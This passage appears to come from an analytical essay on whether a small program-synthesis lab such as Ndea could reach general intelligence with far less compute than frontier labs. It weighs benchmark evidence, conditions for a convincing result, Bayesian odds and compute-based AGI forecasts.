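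An obvious objection is that somebody would have found such an algorithm by now. Byrnes responded by pointing to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He argued that a million-dollar prize had not quickly produced a proof, yet a proof might still turn out to be simple. The comparison shows that a large reward doesn't guarantee an early discovery, but it doesn't show that a simple algorithm exists.

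The brain is stronger evidence that an efficient algorithm exists than that one GPU could run it. Sutskever, who also sees human learning as proof that a better method is possible, warns that neurons may do more computation than people think. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that a human brain performs very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, which would have cost about $200,000 to run in 2025. That is far more than Byrnes has in mind, but Ndea's reported funding would pay for about two hundred such runs. The commenter sees the low price as a reason to expect new methods soon, because researchers can now afford to experiment at the scale of a brain, in which case cheaper compute would again have made a new idea possible.

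Another commenter, Ryan, replies to Byrnes with an argument about compute. He says a new method would probably work badly before it worked well, and the inefficient early versions would first become useful on very large clusters. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody with a data centre would use a cruder version to automate much of AI research. Ryan adds that a simple core need not be quick to develop. A thirty-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, but it took many years of work to develop.

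Byrnes responds that a partly finished version might do nothing that existing systems can't already do, so nobody would know to scale it up. That is possible, but AI ideas have often worked a little before they worked well, and Ryan's account fits the Transformer better. Ryan's reply is most convincing on who would benefit first, but it doesn't settle whether a low-compute algorithm exists. Byrnes's argument doesn't settle this for Ndea either, because the algorithm he expects resembles the brain rather than a search for short programs.

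### When compute buys ideas

All these arguments assume that people supply the ideas, which is becoming less true. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, working a total of about 880,000 hours, or about 440 working years for a person. Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that the computer-checked proof shows the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

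The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, the guiding idea came from people, but the company still used compute to carry it out and reach a mathematical result that experts had failed to reach for decades.

Whitfill and Wu's model shows what this does to the distinction between ideas and compute. Once an AI system can fully replace a researcher, the research workforce becomes

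$$L = H + \frac{A \, K_{\text{inf}}}{c}$$

where *H* is the number of human researchers, *K*_inf is the compute available for running AI researchers, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *c* is the compute that one AI researcher needs when *A* is 1. Compute now pays for both the experiments and the people who think of them. A lab could be short of ideas and fix the problem by buying more chips.

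How well this works for AI research again depends on σ. If agents can replace experiments with more thinking, ten thousand of them could make very rapid progress. If they can't, most will be waiting for results. Mathematics is unusually favourable because software can check a proof with little compute, whereas testing a new learning method may require a large training run. Some AI research lies in between. Patel and Han relay the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could improve training data simply by trying many changes and measuring the results.

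Large numbers of agents also duplicate some of one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this by raising research output to a power λ, which is less than 1 when there is duplication. If λ were 0.5, ten thousand agents would make progress only a hundred times as fast as one. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell likewise argues that the difficulty of dividing and recombining work may limit even millions of virtual researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that people remain a bottleneck as long as AI can do only part of the research.

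In the dispute over program synthesis, the effect is largest on the necessity claim. Even if Chollet is right that AGI requires a new idea, a large lab could still reach AGI first by running enough agents to find that idea. If the agents found a method that worked on one GPU, that would even prove the sufficiency claim, though the experiments that led to it might have taken enormous compute. Small labs can rent agents too. Ndea's fifteen people could test far more ideas with agents than by themselves, but they would be relying on inherited compute.

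## What a venture would have to show, and by when

To prove that a small lab can reach general intelligence, a venture would have to match frontier models on unfamiliar tasks with far less total compute. It would also have to do so before the large labs became as efficient. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, the large labs would erase a hundredfold advantage in about four years. At tenfold a year, they would erase it in two. No venture has come close. Even complete success would prove only the sufficiency claim, because the necessity claim depends on what the large labs fail to do in the meantime.

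### What the founders have promised

Chollet and Knoop want AGI that learns as efficiently as people do, but they don't seem to have published any milestones for Ndea. The closest substitute is a list of hopes for symbolic descent in Summify's account, the first of which is that it will need less training data. Chollet also reportedly favours methods that can scale without constant work by engineers. Outsiders could measure progress on all of these goals, but none has a numerical target, so a system that needed only 10% less data would meet the first.

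ARC-AGI scores alone can't fill the gap. When ARC Prize launched version 3, it warned that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated the warning when GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated it. The games have fixed rules and fixed goals, which the real world mostly lacks. Case and Danger compare ARC-AGI-1 to MNIST, the handwritten digits on which many students train their first image-recognition network. They think ARC-AGI-1 detects the bare minimum of reasoning about new problems. If a score of 99.9% didn't make Astra an AGI, the same score wouldn't show that a small lab like Ndea had built one.

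### Five conditions for a convincing result

A convincing result would have to rule out the common ways a system can look more general or less expensive than it is.

| Condition | Rival explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| The system matches current frontier models on a broad range of unfamiliar tasks | It is a specialist that suits one kind of puzzle |
| The total includes inherited compute | Somebody else's large training run supplied the ability |
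| The system needs no new hand-written primitives for each domain | Its developers supplied the insight |
| It keeps improving as problems grow | The method works only while the search is small |
| Outsiders reproduce the result on tests the venture doesn't run | Tuning, luck or a mistake produced the score |

**Breadth.** Vakde notes that every concept in the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. This makes the test convenient for studying how much a network can learn from a thousand puzzles, but it also lets a system do well by recombining concepts it has practised. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) makes a similar complaint about small solvers such as the Tiny Recursive Model, which train on ARC tasks and so absorb the benchmark's style into their weights.

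A right answer also doesn't guarantee that the system has learned the skill. For each ARC rule, *PotARCin* adds five further tasks: definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion. On the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right output grid 87.6% of the time but passed all five tasks for only 37.6% of the rules. Kimi K2.5 produced the right grid only 63.4% of the time but passed all five tasks for about as many rules (38.6%). Both models are several generations old, and Claude ran at low effort, so the results are weak evidence about current frontier models. But a symbolic program ought to have an advantage on a test like this, since one can read it, edit it and sometimes run it backwards. Ndea could demonstrate that advantage even if the large labs already had near-perfect scores on the ordinary test.

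Training the open LLM in Frieder's contest entry took about 7 × 10²³ operations, by the earlier estimate. A venture that matched the frontier with a hundredth of that compute would have spent roughly $10,000 on the successful run and could afford hundreds of failed ones.

AI assistants that help write the code are a harder case. It seems fair to report their compute separately, because human programmers could have written the same code and the finished system would run without the assistant. But if the central idea came from an assistant, the venture could hardly claim that it didn't need large-scale training.

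There is also plenty of room for savings at run time. ARC Prize calculates that a human brain uses about 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute test session, or less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game. Astra cost over $300 per game. The comparison is crude because Astra's price also covers hardware and profit, but these seem unlikely to explain the whole difference of a few hundred thousandfold.

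**Primitives.** A venture could show that its system extends its own library, as Chollet intends, by locking the code and the initial library before outsiders pick the domains. Its engineers could still write software to read a new file format, but they couldn't add an operation such as "conserve energy" after learning that the new domain was physics.

Instructions to a language model need the same scrutiny. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses* argues that good harness engineering alone can solve a substantial fraction of ARC-AGI-1 using an open model with no ARC-specific training. Human insight can therefore enter a system through its prompts and procedures even when its DSL contains nothing special.

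**Growth.** In the earlier example, a 12-step search took about an hour when the guide left four plausible choices at each step. Doubling the length squares the number of attempts, so a 24-step search would take nearly 2,000 years. With a method that scales well, the work would grow by a modest factor, perhaps four or eight, each time the problem doubled in size. This could happen if the system learned larger building blocks as problems grew, so that the number of steps stayed about the same. A venture could test this on three or four sizes of problem for very little money, and the result would be one of the most informative a program-synthesis lab could publish.

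When ARC Prize announced its verification scheme, it listed fundraising by early-stage start-ups among the reasons for publicising scores. The scheme includes a panel of academics, which helps, but Ndea's founders sit on the ARC Prize Foundation's board, and both reviewed its post on Astra before publication. A second tester with no connection to them would therefore need to reproduce any result Ndea claimed.

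The outsiders should also repeat the training, because testing a finished system can't show how much compute was used to train it. They could sign a confidentiality agreement to keep Ndea's method from larger rivals.

### Grading partial results

Most results will satisfy only some of these conditions. Their value depends on the likelihood ratio *r*, which is the probability of seeing the result if the sufficiency claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Someone who starts at even odds should end at

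$$\frac{r}{1+r}$$

The ratios below are illustrative judgements, not measurements.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the sufficiency claim, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A high public score using another company's frontier model | 1.05 | 51% |
| A contest win on modest hardware with a pretrained open LLM | 1.2 | 55% |
| A moderate score with little or no inherited compute | 1.5 | 60% |
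| A frontier-level score on one hidden test, with little or no inherited compute | 4 | 80% |
| The same locked system matches the frontier in several domains, and outsiders confirm it | 10 | 91% |
| All five conditions, including growth | 20 | 95% |

Poetiq's and Confluence's scores belong in the top row, as does the score of a 2025 system that *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses* describes. That system reached 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 with xAI's Grok 4 at $8.42 a puzzle. It used evolutionary search to improve plain-English instructions instead of the Python programs its predecessor used, so its score doesn't clearly support program synthesis, though it may support search. The contest entries by Frieder and Tufa Labs belong in the second row, and those by Vakde and by Case and Danger in the third. The 76-million-weight network that Faisal mentions may also belong in the third row, depending on where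 its training data came from.

Moderate scores on ARC puzzles all share the same weakness, that ARC puzzles have short rules, so they should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence. Ten independent results with a ratio of 1.5 would multiply to a ratio of 58 and a probability of 98%, but ten moderate ARC scores can't be multiplied this way. Moving from the third row to the fourth would matter much more than another such score, and no venture has done it.

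### Why success would prove more than failure

Suppose, again purely for illustration, that the sufficiency claim has even odds. If it is true, so that the right idea really is what small labs lack, a particular venture has a 20% chance of meeting all five conditions by 2030. If it is false, the venture still has a 1% chance of appearing to meet them, through some error that the outsiders miss. The overall chance of success is then about 10.5%, which is close to the low end of Chollet's reported odds. Bayes' rule gives:

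$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.20}{0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.01} \approx 95\%$$

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.80}{0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.99} \approx 45\%$$

A venture's failure changes the probability so little because failure was likely either way. If AI needs a rare idea, most labs that look for one will not find it. Silence is even weaker evidence than failure, since a lab that succeeded might keep it secret. If three in ten successes stayed secret, hearing nothing by 2030 would leave the probability at 46%.

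The five conditions matter in this calculation because they keep the chance of an impressive but misleading result at 1%. With looser standards, that chance might be 10%, and success would then raise the probability only to 67%.

More ventures or better odds change the results considerably. In the last row of the table, each venture's chance of a misleading success is 0.1% instead of 1%.

| Ventures | Chance that each succeeds if the claim is true | After at least one success | After no success |
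|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 95% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 98% | 29% |
| 10 | 20% | 90% | 11% |
| 10 | 2% | 95% | 45% |

If ten ventures each had a 20% chance of success and all failed, that would be strong evidence against the claim. One success among the ten would be slightly less convincing than success by a single venture, because ten ventures have ten chances to make a mistake that nobody notices. If each had only a 2% chance, the ten together would provide about as much evidence as one venture with a 20% chance.

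The table treats the ventures as independent, which overstates the evidence they can provide. Ten labs that all search for short programs with a neural guide could all fail for the same reason. Most of the companies discussed earlier also aren't testing the sufficiency claim, since they rent or download large models. Only Ndea and the research side of Symbolica clearly are. If each had a 20% chance of succeeding if the claim were true, and both failed, the probability of the claim would fall from 50% to about 40%. The failure of these two small companies by 2030 therefore wouldn't justify confidently rejecting the idea.

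None of this changes the probability of the necessity claim. If the two claims start out independent at even odds, success by a small lab raises the sufficiency claim to 95% and leaves the necessity claim at 50%. A stall at the large labs would make the necessity claim more likely. Suppose frontier models still failed the venture's tasks after developers had increased training compute a hundredfold. If that outcome were 60% likely when the necessity claim is true and 10% likely when it is false, the claim's probability would rise to 86%. The most persuasive evidence would be a long stall that ended as soon as the large labs copied the venture's idea, because it would show that the idea was what their models had been missing.

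### How long an advantage lasts

Suppose a new method reaches some level of ability with *S* times less compute than existing methods, and ordinary progress cuts the compute that existing methods need by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years they need *g*ᵗ times less. They match the new method when *g*ᵗ = *S*, so

$$t = \frac{\ln S}{\ln g}$$

The measured values of *g* vary a lot, and the deadline varies with them:

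| Saving *S* | *g* = 2 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 100-fold | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 1,000-fold | 10 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |

A venture's claimed saving means little without the date of the methods it beat, because existing methods may have improved by the time the venture publishes. If Ndea already had a method a hundred times more efficient than those of December 2026 but didn't publish it until December 2028, existing methods would have improved ninefold by then at *g* = 3, leaving an elevenfold advantage. At *g* = 10, there would be no advantage left.

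The formula also measures savings in compute rather than ability. A lab that needs a hundredth of the usual compute could match a conventional model trained with a hundred times its own. That would be an important discovery, but a rival with a thousand times the lab's compute would still be ahead. The first condition is therefore very demanding for a small lab, especially as its rivals' compute advantage is growing.

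Test scores have moved even faster than the formula suggests. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best frontier model scored 0.51% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 at the launch in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. That month, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the July score "scandalous", which was fair at the time, but in September Astra scored 62.7% with the same standard harness.

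Each version of the test has also lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, until the o3 preview. Chollet considered ARC-AGI-2 saturated after one year, and with the provider adapter, Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in a little over five months. Three cases are too few to show that this will continue, and the Foundation may design a tougher test next time. Still, a small lab that wants to succeed where large models fail should expect to have months rather than years to do it.

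Money is a looser constraint. If Ndea raised the unconfirmed $43.5 million in January 2026, the earlier assumptions about pay and GPU prices imply that it would last until early 2029 with 600 GPUs, or until the end of 2033 with 100. Ndea can therefore wait longer for results if its research needs little compute, as its founders are betting, though its investors may be less patient.

Chollet's own date for AGI, about 2030, sets the outer limit. If somebody else builds AGI by then, a small lab could still prove the sufficiency claim, but it would be far less important. A reasonable timetable, working back from 2030, might be:

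| By the end of | Result that would keep the bet on course |
|---|---|
| 2027 | A system with little inherited compute comes close to frontier models on a newly released test |
| 2028 | The same system, with its code locked, does so in several other domains, at a hundredth of the compute that the methods of that year need |
| 2030 | Outsiders confirm all five conditions |

A hundredfold saving at the end of 2028 would last until early 2033 at *g* = 3, and until the end of 2030 even at *g* = 10. A tenfold saving could disappear before anyone finished checking it. Missing one of these dates wouldn't prove the bet wrong, because basic research is rarely done on schedule. But a lab with nothing to show by the end of 2028 would have two years to find its method, show that it works in many domains and have others reproduce it.

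### ARC-AGI-4 and the test of invention

The next newly released test may be ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says the Foundation plans to launch in the first quarter of 2027. It will focus on what the organisers call the invention gap, using tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones. Little else about the design is public. Case and Danger sketch how their solver might be extended to the test. They describe its subject as open-ended innovation and note that no official release material existed when they wrote. In September, the Foundation said it was looking for ways to evaluate both open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement.

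The nine-cell puzzle from the beginning shows what the difference might be. Its DSL could mirror a grid, rotate it and turn blue cells red. A solver without `half_turn` could build it from the two mirror operations, which is only a new combination of old parts. But no combination of the four primitives can express "turn the larger shape red", because none of them involves size. A solver would have to invent the concepts of shape and size, which plain enumeration over a fixed set of primitives can never do. A system with a richer language, which can define new operations from very basic ones, at least has a chance. Invention is therefore a good test for Ndea, which wants its library to grow, but a poor one for a solver with a handwritten library.

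Frontier models may not find it hard. Faisal says the Foundation believes AI can now exhaustively work through open problems once somebody has formalised them. Its examples are OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. It thinks these drew on the same abilities to find goals, plan, remember and explore as the games of ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation may be right about that, but mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and it is hard to believe that the proof contains no new ideas. The Foundation will need to explain what it counts as invention if it excludes such a proof.

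Inventions are also harder to score than grid puzzles. A puzzle has one correct answer, but a test's designers can't list inventions that nobody has made yet. They could judge an invention by its results, as AlphaEvolve's developers did with automatic scores, or measure how many bits a solver's theory saves in describing the data. The second option would suit Ndea so well that Chollet's two roles would raise more suspicion of bias than they did with coloured grids.

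If a small system with little inherited compute did well on ARC-AGI-4 while frontier models stayed near zero for a year, it would be the best evidence yet for both claims. If frontier models saturated it by the autumn with no change of method, the necessity claim would be seriously weakened. The most likely outcome may be that frontier models improve quickly and people disagree about which of their new training methods count as new ideas.

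### What would count against the necessity claim

If a scaled-up language model reached general intelligence before anyone found a different route, that would refute the necessity claim. It would also make Chollet's remark that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", one of his best known, look very odd. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revived the remark a month after Astra's release. Chollet could still argue that AGI would have arrived even sooner without OpenAI, but he would persuade few people.

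People will disagree about whether the winning system was a scaled-up language model. The claim that scaling is not enough has appeared in versions of different strength. *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) makes a narrow claim, that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". According to The Decoder, his evidence is that GPT-4.5 scored only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1 despite its size. This version has held up well, though few labs still rely on pretraining alone. The Foundation's website makes a broader claim, that "scaling alone will not produce general intelligence".

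In December 2025 ARC Prize also described reasoning systems as being as important as the invention of LLMs, and said that AGI still needed new ideas. By that standard, OpenAI's reasoning models were a new idea, so their success supports the claim. But if every useful addition by a large lab counts as a new idea, no result could refute the claim. Within two years, developers closed most of the gaps that ARC-AGI-2 exposed, and one can still argue that doing so took more than scaling up.

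The necessity claim can be tested by listing the present methods in advance. As of December 2026 they include Transformers, pretraining on text and images, reinforcement learning, long reasoning, tool use, and memory that carries over from one step to the next. If developers reach AGI with these methods, more compute, and the usual small improvements, the claim is false. If they need a single addition that cuts the compute required tenfold, or that gives their models an ability that a hundredfold increase in compute had failed to produce, the claim is still true in some form. But it would then apply to AI research in general, and would no longer be a reason to invest in a small lab.

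Weaker evidence can accumulate before anyone reaches AGI. Every ability that rises steadily with compute counts a little against the necessity claim, and every ability that stays flat counts a little for it. The claim could fail quickly, but support can only build slowly because it takes time to establish that an ability has stayed flat. At the 4.1-fold annual growth in compute cited earlier, a hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years, so nobody could observe a full stall that began today until the spring of 2030.

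### Consequences for forecasts based on compute

Some forecasters estimate how much effective compute AGI would need and work out when developers will have it. Suppose AGI takes *R* times the effective compute of today's largest training run. If physical compute grows by a factor *k* each year and methods improve by *g*, the wait is

$$T = \frac{\ln R}{\ln (g \times k)}$$

With *R* = 10,000, *g* = 3 and *k* = 4.1, AGI arrives in 3.7 years, around August 2030. The value of *R* is only an assumption, and real forecasts assign probabilities to many values.

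A small lab's success would first lower *R*. If its method needed a hundredth of the compute, even at large scale, the wait would shrink by only ln 100 / ln 12.3, or about 1.8 years, because the forecast already assumes that effective compute grows about twelvefold every year. The saving would have a bigger effect on who could build AGI. A project that had cost $1 billion would cost $10 million, which hundreds of companies could afford, and forecasts based only on the largest data centres would leave out most of them.

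If the necessity claim is true, the formula doesn't apply, since no amount of growth in compute is enough without the idea. The date then depends on when somebody finds it. With a 5% chance of discovery each year, the median wait is about 13.5 years. Forecasters who aren't sure which model is right should mix them, and the main outcomes would shift the mixture in different directions:

| Outcome | Sufficiency claim | Necessity claim | Change to a compute-based forecast |
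|---|---|---|---|
| A small venture meets all five conditions while frontier models stall | Much stronger | Stronger | Replace the old trend with one based on the new method |
| A small venture meets them and frontier models match it without using its idea | Much stronger | Weaker | Move the date forward and count more possible developers |
| A scaled-up language model reaches AGI first | About the same | False | Keep the method and check the estimate of *R* |
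| No AGI by 2030, but abilities still rise with compute | Slightly weaker | Slightly weaker | Raise *R* and move the date back |
| No AGI by 2030, and important abilities stay flat | Slightly weaker | Stronger | Give more weight to the wait for a discovery |

As an example of the last row, suppose the compute model gives an 80% chance of AGI by the end of 2032, and the discovery model gives 26%, based on a 5% chance each year for six years. A forecaster who finds the two models equally plausible should put the chance at 53%. If a stall then raised the probability of the necessity claim to 86%, the forecast would fall to 34%. Accounting for the time spent waiting for the stall would lower it further.

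AI agents that do research complicate the discovery model. If a large lab's agents raised the annual chance of finding the missing idea from 5% to 10%, the forecast would rise back to 51%, nearly where it started. So a forecaster who became convinced that progress in AI depends on a missing idea would still need to know how much compute labs were using to search for it.
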